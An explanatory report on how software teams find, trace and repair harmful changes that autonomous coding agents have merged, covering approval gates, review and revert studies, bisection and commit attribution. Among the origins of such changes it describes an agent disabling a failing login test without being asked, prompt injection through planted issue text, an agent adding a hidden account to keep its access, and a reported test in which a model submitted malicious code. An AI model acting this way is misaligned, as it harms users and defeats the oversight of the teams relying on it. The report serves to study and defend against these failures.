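# Remediating harmful changes that autonomous coding agents have already merged into software

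## What counts as a harmful merged change

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task in several steps, editing files and running commands with little or no supervision at each step. Well-known examples include OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cognition's Devin and Cursor. Software teams adopted them quickly. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study of more than 120,000 code repositories that estimated adoption at between 22% and 29% in February 2026. An agent's work usually reaches the public the way a human programmer's does, as a change merged into a project's shared code. Some of these changes cause harm. Remediation means stopping the harm, repairing it, telling those affected and compensating them for their losses.

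### From task to release

Suppose an online shop charges its Norwegian customers the wrong tax. Someone on the team describes the problem in an issue, an entry in the project's task list, and assigns it to an agent. The agent reads the code, may draft a plan, and edits files on a branch, a working copy separate from the main code. It saves its edits as commits, which are labelled bundles of edits, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. Automated checks build the program and run its tests. A reviewer reads the change and approves it or asks for more work. The pull request is then merged, or accepted into the project's main code, and a release puts the merged code into service for the shop's customers. Some teams release automatically after every merge, while others might release a month of merges together.

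In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) divided this path into nine events and read the documentation of four agents to see where a person has to act. They listed fifteen mechanisms that can block work until a check happens. The vendors describe thirteen of these as things a team can switch on, switch off or get permission to bypass. For every step, at least one product can be configured to let an agent proceed alone.

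An agent can even start work without a person. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, offers automations that run its Copilot agent on a schedule or in response to an event. Agents ordinarily plan, edit, commit and open the pull request themselves. Claude Code and Cursor can wait for a person to approve a plan before editing, but only if the person has chosen that mode. By default, GitHub waits for someone with write access to click a button before running the checks, though an administrator can remove this step. Farrag and Saber point out that the button requires only a click, so a user can approve without reading any of the code.

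Approval of a pull request used to imply that a person had approved it, but Cursor's product *PR Routing & Approval* can now do so. It scores the pull request for risk and can approve it if the risk is within a ceiling the team set beforehand. It waits about eight minutes for Cursor's other AI reviewers, and withholds approval if they are still running or have found something a person needs to review. If one of those reviewers never started on the latest commit, the product decides without it.

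Vendors have different rules for how agents merge code, and some vendors' rules are inconsistent. GitHub bars its Copilot agent from approving or merging the pull requests it writes, and bars the person who requested the work from approving them. But if a user turns on GitHub's Agent Merge feature, a Copilot session reads the pull request, fixes whatever is blocking it and merges it as soon as the platform's rules allow. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews many of the agent's actions in the user's place. As of November 2026, this mode by default blocks the merge of any pull request that no human has approved, but it lets the agent push commits directly to the project's main branch unless the project's protection rules forbid it. A direct push skips the pull request and its review, so counts of pull requests don't include it.

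Auto mode also blocks releases by default, and Devin asks for approval before deploying an application to its own hosting. Neither safeguard helps a team whose systems release every merge automatically.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that deliberately made human review of pull requests optional. Codex agents wrote the entire product and often merged their own pull requests. About 1,500 pull requests were merged in the five months from late August 2025. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes far faster than people can read them, correcting a mistake takes little effort, while waiting causes long delays. He grants that the policy would be irresponsible at a slower pace, and the product had hundreds of internal users and a few outside testers rather than paying customers. His argument also depends on later changes being able to correct earlier mistakes,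 which they cannot do once records have leaked.

### How much of it anyone reviews

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 agent pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects and found that 20,621 of them (61.4%) had no recorded review by a human or a machine. Another 7,625 had reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human review. The 61.4% figure is often quoted, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (September 2026) cite it as the share with no recorded human review, which understates that share.

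Even the corrected number does not measure the share of merged changes that nobody read. It includes pull requests that were never merged, and Duma and colleagues had to count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer read it and merged it without commenting. In addition, 28% of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent rather than reviews. The data are also old. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who used the same collection, date its merged agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025.

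In projects where the sample included both agent and human pull requests, 69.9% of the agent ones and 69.2% of the human ones had no recorded human review. Pull requests in those projects seem to often lack review records, whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced the pull requests of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. Among merged agent pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human pull requests. The share in the median project was near zero in every month, so the unreviewed merges come from a minority of projects.

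Averaged across projects, 40.1% of agent pull requests had only one human in the discussion, the user who had set the agent to work, while 21.5% of human pull requests had only their author. Those agent pull requests had an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but not if the user does. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent work gets more independent review than human work under the first definition and less under the second. For catching harm, the user is surely better than no reviewer but worse than a colleague, because any blind spot in the request is also the user's.

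### The definition and four origins

A merged change is harmful if it causes people a loss they did not accept, or exposes them to one, regardless of what the agent or its user intended.

Loss here covers money, data, privacy, safety and working time. The people who bear it may be the shop's customers, its staff, or strangers whose own software depends on its code, and only they can accept it. A reviewer who approves a pull request does not accept a leak of customers' addresses on the customers' behalf. A team that knowingly slows down its own reports to speed up the checkout has accepted the slowdown, so the change is not harmful in this sense. The definition sets no minimum size, so a bug that wastes ten minutes of a clerk's day qualifies. The size of the loss matters later, when deciding how much remediation the change deserves.

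The definition of a harmful merged change excludes intent because a customer who has paid twice needs the same refund whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker manipulated it. The cause matters when the team investigates what else might be wrong.

The most familiar source of harmful changes is plain error, where the agent attempts the task and gets it wrong. GitHub's advice to reviewers mentions calls to interfaces that do not exist and validation logic that an agent has duplicated in several places. A call to a missing interface will probably fail the first time it runs. Duplicated logic is worse because someone may later tighten one copy and miss the others.

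Sometimes an agent makes the requested fix and, in the same pull request, a change nobody asked for. For example, it might correct a tax calculation but also disable a test of the login page because the test kept failing. Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions that go beyond the user's request by default, and its list of blocked actions includes deleting or force-passing tests that guard security. Disabling the login test could also be called an error of judgement, and the line between such errors and unrequested changes is not sharp. To find the disabled test, someone has to read the whole list of edits, because checking the tax calculation against the issue won't reveal it.

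An attacker can also plant text that the agent will read and mistake for instructions (prompt injection). For example, an issue might include a request to add a small library that the attacker controls. GitHub removes hidden characters from what its agent reads, never shows it comments from people without write access, and by default has automations ignore events that such people trigger. These filters do little to stop visible, plausible text that a trusted colleague pastes in from elsewhere. A team that finds one such change should check for others in every task where an agent read the same text.

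The remaining origin is an agent pursuing an aim that neither its user nor an attacker gave it. For instance, it might add a hidden account to preserve its access after the task ends. This origin is the hardest to establish because a careless programmer could have written the same lines. The evidence has to come from outside the code, such as false statements by the agent about what it did, or the same pointless edit in unrelated tasks. Such suspicions are now plausible because Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. A team that seriously suspects an agent of this should not let the same agent write the repair.

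A user who orders sabotage also produces a harmful merged change. The four origins cover only harm that the user did not want.

### What the definition leaves out

A bad change that a reviewer rejects before the merge normally leaves nothing to remediate. However, automated checks run the proposed code, sometimes with access to passwords and keys. GitHub warns that letting these checks run without approval may let unreviewed code write to the project or read its secrets. A change can therefore do damage without being merged. Closing the pull request will not undo that damage, and the team has to replace the keys.

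A destructive command that an agent runs directly on a live system is also not a harmful merged change, because there was no pull request in which a reviewer could have caught it and there is no merged text to revert. Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database this way in July 2025, and press accounts of the AWS Cost Explorer outage that December describe an agent acting directly on a running environment. The classification depends on how the change reached the system, not on the damage it did. If an agent writes a script that deletes the same database, and the script goes through a pull request and runs at the next release, that is a harmful merged change.

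Finally, the agent's own software can have a flaw, such as one that lets a malicious web page read files on the user's computer. The agent's vendor fixes this by updating its product, and the user's project may contain nothing wrong. If the flaw also let someone slip code into the project, the project must be repaired separately, because the vendor's update fixes only the agent.

### Three invented cases

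The agent's tax fix adds an invoice page that never checks whether the person requesting an invoice is allowed to see it. Anyone who changes the number in the web address can read a stranger's invoice. Nobody does, and fourteen months later an engineer notices the flaw and fixes it. Under the definition, the change was harmful for as long as the page was in service, because it exposed customers to a loss of privacy they had not accepted. It was not harmful while the page was merged but out of service, because no customer was at risk. Exposure requires a definite route from the change to a loss, which here is the number in the web address. The general likelihood of bugs is not such a route, so a large merge is not harmful merely because every large program has undiscovered flaws. Counting only losses that have already happened would make the statistics tidier, but the team would have nothing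 to remediate until someone had read the invoices. The team also usually can't be sure that nobody exploited a flaw, only that it found no misuse in its surviving logs.

In the next case, an agent writes a nightly job in March that saves customer records to a folder only staff can open. In June, another change opens the folder to the public so that the shop can serve product photos from it, and the records leak. Both changes did what was requested, and removing either would have prevented the leak, so a simple test of cause identifies both. It works better to judge each change against the code it joined. The March job exposed nobody because the folder was closed when the job was merged. The June change exposed the customer records already in the folder as soon as it went live, so it is the harmful merged change. This conclusion is harder to accept if the March agent left no note or test to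 show that the folder had to stay closed. Many engineers would then call the March job defective, with some justification, but the definition is about exposure rather than workmanship. It does not settle who was at fault, or even which change to alter, since moving the records may be easier than closing the folder.

Last, suppose an agent proposes code that pastes whatever a customer types straight into a database command, a well-known way to let attackers in. A reviewer renames some variables, corrects a date format and merges the result, which is possible because GitHub lets people push commits directly to the agent's branch. The merged change is harmful despite the reviewer's edits, because the definition doesn't depend on who wrote the change. Authorship does matter when counting harmful changes "by agents", since the reviewer could have introduced the unsafe command and the agent would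 then have had no part in the harm. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent pull requests and found commits added by a reviewer in 7.7%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who left out Codex because it does not sign its commits, found that only 54.1% of merged agent pull requests consisted wholly of commits they could attribute to an agent. The results differ partly because the second study counted any unmarked commit as human, while nearly half of the first study's sample came from Codex and had almost no reviewer edits. By either measure, mixed authorship is common enough that a count needs a separate rule for deciding whose lines caused the harm.

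## How often merged agent changes are later fixed or reverted

There seems to be no direct count of harmful merged changes, because it would require finding out who was harmed, and how, after each merge. Researchers count repairs instead. A repair can be a revert, which is a new change that undoes the text edits of an earlier one, or a forward fix, which corrects the fault and keeps the rest of the earlier change. Two studies from September 2026 counted repairs in public GitHub projects using AIDev, a collection of pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Both cover the agents as they were between December 2024 and July 2025. In the first study, merged Codex changes were reverted about half as often as human ones. In the second, merged agent changes needed fixing about 1.6 times as often as human ones.

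### Reverts within 90 days

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. Agents had opened about 23,200 of them and people about 3,000, all in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Kraishan identified the file each pull request had changed most and retrieved every later commit to that file from GitHub. A pull request counted as reverted if any of those commits had a message worded like a revert.

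The revert rate on this measure was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were close enough to the human rate that chance could explain the differences. The combined rate for all five agents is only about 7.7% because Codex supplied three quarters of the agent merges.

Kraishan's revert rate for humans looks too high. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), which used an archive of more than 180 million code repositories, reports that between 0.9% and 1.6% of human commits are reverted, depending on the group of projects. A pull request often bundles two or more commits, which accounts for some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from Kraishan's method, since nothing in its description ties the revert to the pull request under study. If someone merges a tax fix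 in March and a colleague reverts an unrelated change to the same file in May, the tax fix counts as reverted. If one commit in a hundred is a revert, a file that receives twelve commits in 90 days has an 11% chance of getting at least one revert, even if nobody touched the original change. The method also misses some real reversals, as Kraishan acknowledges, because a programmer can delete bad code without writing "revert" in the commit message.

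Differences between projects are a likelier explanation for Codex's low revert rate than busy files, since the files Codex changed received slightly more later commits than the files people changed. Kraishan's human pull requests come only from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests, but the agent figures aren't limited to those projects. All five agents together opened 9,750 pull requests in the 810 projects, while the revert analysis includes 17,756 Codex merges. At least 8,000 of those merges come from projects with no human pull requests to compare them with. Some of those teams may rarely revert changes because of their habits, such as repairing every mistake with a new change. Codex may have done better than people, but this comparison can't separate the agent's effect on the revert rate from the effect of the projects that chose it.

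### Verified fixes within 30 days

For each agent merge in projects with at least 500 stars, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a later pull request labeled "fix" that merged in the same project within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored overlaps in files that nearly every pull request touches, such as changelogs. Of 4,505 agent merges, 22.9% had at least one candidate fix.

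Most candidates did not repair the earlier change, because later fixes to the same file often concern unrelated bugs. Two researchers therefore read 50 pairs of pull requests to judge whether the second repaired something the first had introduced, and they agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the remaining 4,700 or so pairs, including those for human merges. In a sample that a researcher checked, 54 of the 60 fixes the model had identified were real. Of the 4,505 agent merges, 203 (4.5%) had a verified fix.

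The comparison with people covers a shorter period because the human pull requests in the collection stop on June 28, 2025. In that period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent merges had a verified fix, against 2.34% of 4,063 human merges. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues then compared agent and human merges only within the same project, so that differences between projects would not affect the comparison. The odds of a fix (merges with one divided by merges without one) were 1.62 times as high for agents. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the data are consistent with odds that are anywhere from slightly higher to more than double. For both agents and people, half of the fixes came in the first week after the merge.

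The ratio mostly describes Codex and Devin, because the June data cutoff left only four Cursor merges with a full 30 days of history and no Copilot merges with a verified fix.

The results may also be biased against the agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes only among the pull requests in their own data, which includes the agents' pull requests but only a sample of the human ones. People wrote 89% of the fixes the researchers found for human merges, so the missing human pull requests are more likely to contain fixes to human work than fixes to agent work. This would make human merges look better than they were. The researchers argue that they treated both groups fairly by applying the same rules to each, but that would be enough only if the pool of possible fixes were equally complete for both, which it probably isn't.

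### Both counts for 1,000 merges

The table below shows both sets of results as repairs per 1,000 merges. The figure of 77 for all agents is calculated from Kraishan's separate rates.

| Who opened the merged pull request | Reverts counted within 90 days | Merges with a verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 61 | 55 |
| Devin | 145 | 37 |
| Copilot | 125 | 35 |
| Cursor | 114 | 52 |
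| Claude Code | 105 | 32 |
| All five agents | 77 | 45 |
| All five agents, up to June 28, 2025 | no figure | 37 |
| People | 115 | 23 (up to June 28, 2025) |

Codex has the fewest reverts and the most fixes, while Devin has the most reverts and a middling number of fixes. The rankings can differ because the columns count different events. If someone repairs a bug in a Codex change with a follow-up pull request, the change counts as fixed but usually not as reverted. A change that someone cancels outright counts only as reverted, unless the new pull request is labelled as a fix. Teams also have less reason to revert when an agent can repair the code within minutes, particularly since an automatic revert can fail once other changes have built on that code. Agent work could therefore draw more fixes but fewer reverts than human work.

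The longer window explains less of the difference than it might seem. Fixes cluster in the first week, so extending the window from 30 to 90 days should not triple the number of real repairs. But it does allow two more months for unrelated reverts in the same file.

The count of verified fixes is stronger evidence on whether agent changes need more repair than human ones, because it links each repair to its cause and compares the two groups on the same basis. In the shared window, agents had about 13 more fixed merges per 1,000 than people did, or about 12 after correcting for the model's mistaken verdicts. The difference is modest, and the uneven sample may account for part of it. The rows for single agents are much weaker evidence. For example, the Claude Code fix rate is based on two fixed merges out of 63.

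### Measurements of newer agents

Khosravani and Mockus point out that even the May 2026 release of AIDev contains no agent pull requests from after July 2025. It also contains little of Claude Code's work, which is often committed directly without a pull request. In the period AIDev covers, they found Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories, while AIDev had Claude Code pull requests from only 1,915.

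Xia and Miller (2026) have the most useful newer data. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* covers commits merged into 182 active projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They followed each added line until a later commit changed or deleted it, then classified the purpose of that later commit. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. After adjustment for project and file type, the bug-fix rate was 51% higher for agent lines (confidence interval 6% to 116%). This agrees with the excess of verified fixes in the older data, but the percentages are not comparable because one large pull request can contribute thousands of lines.

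Xia and Miller's estimate for reverts was 42% higher for agent lines, but the interval runs from 43% lower to 254% higher, which is too wide to show whether agent lines are reverted more or less often.

Khosravani and Mockus counted reverts of whole commits up to autumn 2025 and found that revert rates differed by tool. Claude Code commits had a revert rate of 1.1%, compared with 1.6% for human commits in the same projects. Aider, an open-source tool that programmers run in a terminal, had a rate of 0.17%, compared with 0.90% for human commits. OpenHands, another open-source agent, had a rate of 1.38%, compared with 1.03% for human commits. Like Kraishan's results, these figures suggest that reverts depend more on the tool and its typical use than on whether an AI wrote the code.

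Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found a more favourable result for agents. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones, all from Python projects and opened by November 20, 2025. They searched commit messages for words such as "bug" and "crash" to find fixes, then used the SZZ algorithm to trace each fix to the commit that introduced the fault. Agent pull requests contained commits flagged by SZZ about as often as human ones, or slightly less often. But in an earlier evaluation, only 39% of the commits flagged by this version of SZZ had actually introduced a bug. So many errors in both groups would tend to shrink a real difference between agents and people, and could easily hide an excess as modest as the one in the verified fixes.

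The way researchers classify commits can also determine a study's result. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) re-ran five published study designs on one dataset and found that a single change of method altered each result. One of these was Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes, which depended on how the software sorted commits by purpose. Rahman and colleagues had encountered the same problem in their earlier work. Their keyword rules treated "auth" as a sign of preventive maintenance, and when the search included parts of words, it matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This raised the share of changes to agent code classified as preventive to 29.7%, compared with 18.8% for human code.

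Some researchers measure how soon code is changed for any reason. GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis software, has published reports suggesting that teams revise AI-assisted code more often. The academic evidence is mixed. *Will It Survive?* (2026), which used AIDev, found that later commits changed Codex lines at a rate 31% below the human rate, and Copilot lines at a rate 25% below it. Devin's lines were close to human ones. Rahman and colleagues re-analysed this code in 88 ways. The result for Copilot and the other agents that people supervise closely held up well. Devin's code seemed to need changing sooner in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent, but in only 3 once they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Long survival is weak evidence of quality, because a faulty line also survives if nobody notices the fault.

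None of these measurements extends past May 2026, so they leave out the agents that teams have adopted since.

### Who writes the fixes, and whether anyone could have seen them coming

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also recorded who opened the pull request for each verified fix. The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the 263 fixes to agent merges, people opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened 3.0%. That is about 58 fixes per 1,000 agent merges, with 41 from the same agent and 16 from people. There are more fixes than fixed merges because some merges needed several. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own merges. For Codex's merges, Codex opened 59% of the fixes and people opened 38%. Excluding Codex, whose commits carry no signature, 76.4% of the fix pull requests opened by agents contained only agent commits.

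"The same agent" here means the same product. If a person noticed the wrong tax on an invoice and asked Copilot to repair it, the records would still show Copilot fixing its own work. The figure therefore shows who wrote the repairs, not who found the faults. It probably also understates the human share, because the data include no human pull requests after June 28, 2025, but include agents' pull requests for another month.

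People account for a larger share of later changes under other ways of counting. In Xia and Miller's newer data, people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most modifications of all kinds, including new features, under every counting method they used.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues then checked whether anything visible at the time of the merge could have predicted a later fix. They looked at how long the pull request had been under review, how many commits it contained, how much the code had changed since its first submission, and how many review comments it had received. Across all projects, merges that later needed a fix were nearly the same as the rest, though they had received slightly less review.

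Within a single project, the number of commits was the clearest warning sign of a later fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. Their formula adds one to each commit count, so going from one commit to ten multiplies the odds by about 3.8. If a pull request with one commit has a 4% chance of needing a fix, one with ten commits has a chance of about 14%. Within a project, pull requests with more review comments were also fixed more often, presumably because difficult changes attract both comments and fixes.

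The code in a change helps somewhat to predict whether anyone will later modify it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a model from *Will It Survive?* that made this prediction from the content of the change. It scored 0.671 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Xia and Miller found that projects that merged more pull requests without review had higher rates of later changes to agent-written lines, relative to human-written lines. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share merged without review was associated with an increase of about 6% in this relative rate. However, the six project traits they tested, including this one, together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

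### Faults still in the code

Counts of repairs miss faults that nobody has repaired. Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, can find some of these faults by flagging suspicious patterns, from unused variables to security vulnerabilities.

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, applied the static-analysis tool SonarQube to 1,210 merged agent pull requests that were meant to fix bugs in Python projects. They ran it on the code before and after each merge and counted only the new problems. Their figures for the five agents add up to 190 pull requests (15.7%) that introduced at least one new problem, and 1,190 new problems in total. Of these, 1,059 were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The most common code smell was repeated pieces of text. SonarQube classed only 48 of the problems as bugs, but it gave 41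 of those its highest severity rating. Nearly half of the bugs were calls that passed the wrong number of arguments to a function, which would normally crash the program when it reached that line.

Cynthia and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison, so their results can't show that agents introduce more problems than people do. The totals are also sensitive to a few very large changes. For example, one pull request accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 problems. The five agents did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for the amount of code changed.

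*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines how long such problems last. It covers 302,579 commits marked as involving an AI coding tool, from 6,299 projects, with data up to March 2026. Some of these commits came from programmers working with an assistant, so the study is not limited to autonomous agents. Of every 1,000 commits, about 91 introduced at least one problem, about 17 a security problem, and about 5 an error likely to make the program fail.

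Liu and colleagues could trace 464,900 of the problems to the latest version of each project, where 105,364 of them, or 22.7%, were still present. This survival rate combines all types of problem, and 89.3% of the problems introduced were code smells, so it does not show that nearly a quarter of agents' bugs are never fixed. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that about 14% of the flagged problems were not real and that the software was wrong about whether a problem had survived in about 15% of cases. A problem can also disappear because someone deleted the whole file, even if nobody had noticed the fault.

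Age made little difference to whether a problem remained. Among problems introduced less than three months earlier, 21.3% remained, compared with 22.8% of those older than nine months. If the older and newer problems were otherwise alike, most removals must happen early, and problems not removed in the first weeks tend to stay. The early clustering of verified fixes is consistent with this.

The tools fixed slightly more existing code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed.

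### Why a repair is only a proxy for harm

Many repairs are made to changes that harmed nobody. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) chose not to use reverts as a main outcome because a revert can result from redesign, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) or other routine maintenance. For example, a shop might revert a working checkout page because the sale it advertised had been postponed.

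Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so a project that releases once a month would have repaired many of these faults before any customer used the code. The studies record merges, not releases, so they still count these harmless merges.

These figures also count every repair equally, whether it moves a misplaced button or closes a leak of customers' addresses. The 13 or so additional merges per 1,000 that were later fixed could all have had trivial problems, or a few could matter more than the rest combined.

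Careful teams can look worse than careless ones because thorough tests and good monitoring reveal more faults, which leads to more recorded fixes. This could also distort the comparison between agents and people. If maintainers distrust agent code and inspect it more closely after the merge, they will find more to fix in it, even if it is no worse than code written by people.

These studies can miss serious harm when the repair comes late or isn't labelled as one. The flaw in the invented invoice page went unnoticed for fourteen months, so a study with a 30-day or 90-day window would have recorded a merge with no problems. Real repairs can also take more than a month. Liu and colleagues describe a Devin commit to Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, that used an undefined variable. The affected function failed whenever it reached that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.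 In data-formulator, a Microsoft project, Copilot put a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, and the flaw stayed there for several weeks. The maintainer removed it while refactoring, so a search for pull requests labelled as fixes, or for commits that mention a revert, could easily have missed the repair.

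## How harmful changes are found after merging and traced to an agent

Suppose the shop's Norwegian customers are paying the wrong tax again, a week after a busy release. The team has to notice the error, find the merged change that caused it, and establish who or what wrote that change. Each step needs its own evidence. A customer's complaint can show that the tax is wrong without identifying the change, and the team can find the change without knowing whether an agent, a person or both wrote it. The team can usually stop the harm before it knows the author, but it needs to know the author to decide which other changes to check and whether to keep using the agent.

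### Noticing that something is wrong

Many teams first release a new version to a small share of their customers while software monitors errors and delays. If either rises above a set limit, the software raises an alarm and can automatically return those customers to the old version. This works well for faults that immediately crash the program or slow it down.

Trying a new version on a small share of traffic works badly for rare faults. Suppose a shop takes 50,000 orders a day and sends 1% of them through the new version for one day. A fault that affects one order in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the trial, though it would spoil about five orders a day after the full release. Alarms also miss faults that look like normal operation. A page that shows customers a stranger's invoice can load quickly and without errors, and a wrong tax rate triggers no alarm unless someone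 has set up monitoring for tax totals. The trial can also miss faults in a monthly billing job, which may not run during that time.

Some changes never go through a release, so a staged release offers no protection against them. For example, GitHub projects often contain automation files, which define what the platform does when certain events occur, such as someone opening an issue. A change to one of these files can take effect as soon as it is merged.

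Teams can also scan the merged code repeatedly with static analysis tools. Code that passed an earlier scan can fail a later one, even if nobody has changed it, because the tools gain new rules and researchers keep discovering flaws in libraries that the project already uses.

Scanners increasingly pass their findings to an AI system that writes the fix. GitHub's *Found means fixed* (2024) introduced Copilot Autofix, which suggests fixes for a scanner's alerts. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes a more independent version, which explores the relevant files, proposes a fix, reruns the original scan to confirm that the alert is gone, and then opens a pull request. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the alert closes automatically once the fix is merged and the next scan finishes.

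A closed alert shows only that the scanner no longer finds the pattern. The repair may have broken something else. GitHub reported in 2024 that its repair tool covered more than 90% of alert types in four programming languages, and that developers could fix over two-thirds of the supported alerts with little or no editing. Both figures are based on alerts, so they leave out faults that the scanner missed. Scanners are weakest on faults that depend on what the business intended, such as showing an invoice to the wrong customer, because no general rule specifies which customers may see which invoices.

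AI systems can search for a wider range of faults, but someone has to check what they find. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Fewer than one in twenty raw findings led to a separate report, though some of the others may have been duplicates. A small team sorting through the raw findings without that help could easily miss a serious one.

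Outside security researchers find some of the flaws that scanners miss. Many companies invite them to look for flaws under agreed rules, often for a reward. Researchers try what an attacker would, including combinations of steps that no scanner has a rule for. But they look for security flaws and won't notice other errors, such as charging customers in Norway too much tax. They can seldom see private code, and they have more reason to examine a famous company than a small shop. An outsider who finds a flaw may also exploit it instead of reporting it.

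Users report ordinary errors, such as double charges and lost orders, but only after the harm has happened, and only if they notice it and mind. A customer who paid too little tax has no reason to complain. A customer whose address leaked may never learn which shop leaked it, and outside developers whose software depends on the shop's code may not know whom to tell.

The alarms, the scanner and the customers would probably all have missed the flaw in the invented invoice page for all fourteen months, but a researcher who tried changing the number in the web address would have found it within minutes.

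### Finding the change responsible

If a team releases every merge separately and an alarm goes off minutes after a release, the latest change is the most likely cause. Often there are many more candidates. Suppose a program calculated tax correctly a month ago but gets it wrong today, with 1,024 merges in between. Checking the versions one at a time could take more than a thousand tests.

A binary search needs about ten tests. The programmer first tests the version halfway through the month. If the tax is right in that version, the faulty change came later, and if it is wrong, the faulty change came at that point or earlier. Either way, 512 candidates remain. The next test leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Git, which most projects use to store their code's history, has a command for this, "git bisect". It can run unattended if the programmer supplies a script that tests for the fault.

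A binary search through *n* merges takes about log₂ *n* tests, so doubling the number of merges adds only one test. The OpenAI team that merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months could search all of them in eleven tests. A large number of agent changes therefore doesn't make the bad one much harder to find, as long as the test is reliable.

The test must be reliable because each result rules out half of the remaining candidates, and one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If a test gives the right answer 95% of the time, ten tests in a row have only about a 60% chance of all being right. The fault also has to appear once and stay. If someone repaired the tax calculation during the month and a later change broke it again, the search may stop at the earlier break. Versions that fail to build can't be tested, so the search may end with several suspect changes. If the government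 changed the tax rate, last month's version would also charge the wrong tax today, and no merge caused the fault.

The method also has trouble with changes that are harmful only together. In the invented leak, an agent's March job saved customer records to a private folder, and a June change opened the folder to the public. Every version before the June change passes a test for exposed records, so the search correctly ends at that change. But the search doesn't show that the March job was involved, so the team may close the folder, which also hides its product photos from the public, and never consider moving the records instead.

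The search fails if the team tests each half of the changes separately on top of the last good version. With the March job in one half and the June change in the other, both halves pass, and the team can't tell where to look next. Testing every pair among 1,024 changes could take 523,776 tests. A better way is to keep all of one half in place while searching the other, then swap. This finds both changes in about twenty tests, provided that the program still runs when changes are combined out of order.

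Two agents working in parallel can create such a pair even when each does its task correctly. For example, one might rename a function while the other adds a call to the old name. Each change passes its checks alone, but the program fails once both are merged.

When the team already knows which line is faulty, it can skip the search and look up the last commit that changed that line. This is quick, but a commit that only reformatted the file will appear as the source of every line it changed, and an omission, such as a missing permission check, has no line to look up. The SZZ algorithm automates this kind of lookup, which helps explain its many false results.

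Either method may trace a change only to a whole pull request. Many projects "squash" a pull request when they merge it, combining all its commits into one. The main code's history then has a single entry for what may be months of edits by several authors. To find out who made a particular edit, someone has to check the original commits, which may no longer exist.

### Establishing who wrote it

Attributing a change means establishing which agent produced it and under whose instructions. The easiest clue is the account that made the change. Copilot's cloud agent and Devin act through their own accounts, so GitHub lists the product as the author of the pull request. An agent running on a programmer's computer usually commits under the programmer's name, so its work looks human. Reviewers sometimes add commits to an agent's pull request, so a bot account can also get credit for work the agent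 didn't do.

Another clue is a co-author line at the end of the commit message, which begins "Co-authored-by" and gives a name and an email address. Claude Code adds one by default, though users can switch it off. GitHub shows the named party as an author of the commit, but Git does not check whether the line is true, and anyone can delete it or type it by hand. Codex's commits in the AIDev collection had no agent mark.

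Even an accurate co-author line typically names only the product, not the person who gave the instructions or the lines the agent wrote. An agent that wrote a whole program and a tool that corrected one character can receive the same credit.

Signed commits are much harder to fake. The signature is a cryptographic code, not a name in the commit message. The signer's software computes it from the commit's contents and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the commit and that nobody has altered it since. Signing is optional unless a project requires it.

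A valid signature shows whose key signed the commit, not who wrote the code. An agent on a programmer's laptop may be able to sign with the programmer's key. When someone squashes a pull request on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the combined commit with its own key, and the signatures on the original commits do not carry over. Farrag and Saber note a similar limit in tools such as in-toto and Sigstore, which help record how software was produced. These tools can establish that a named identity ran a step, but not that a person reviewed the change.

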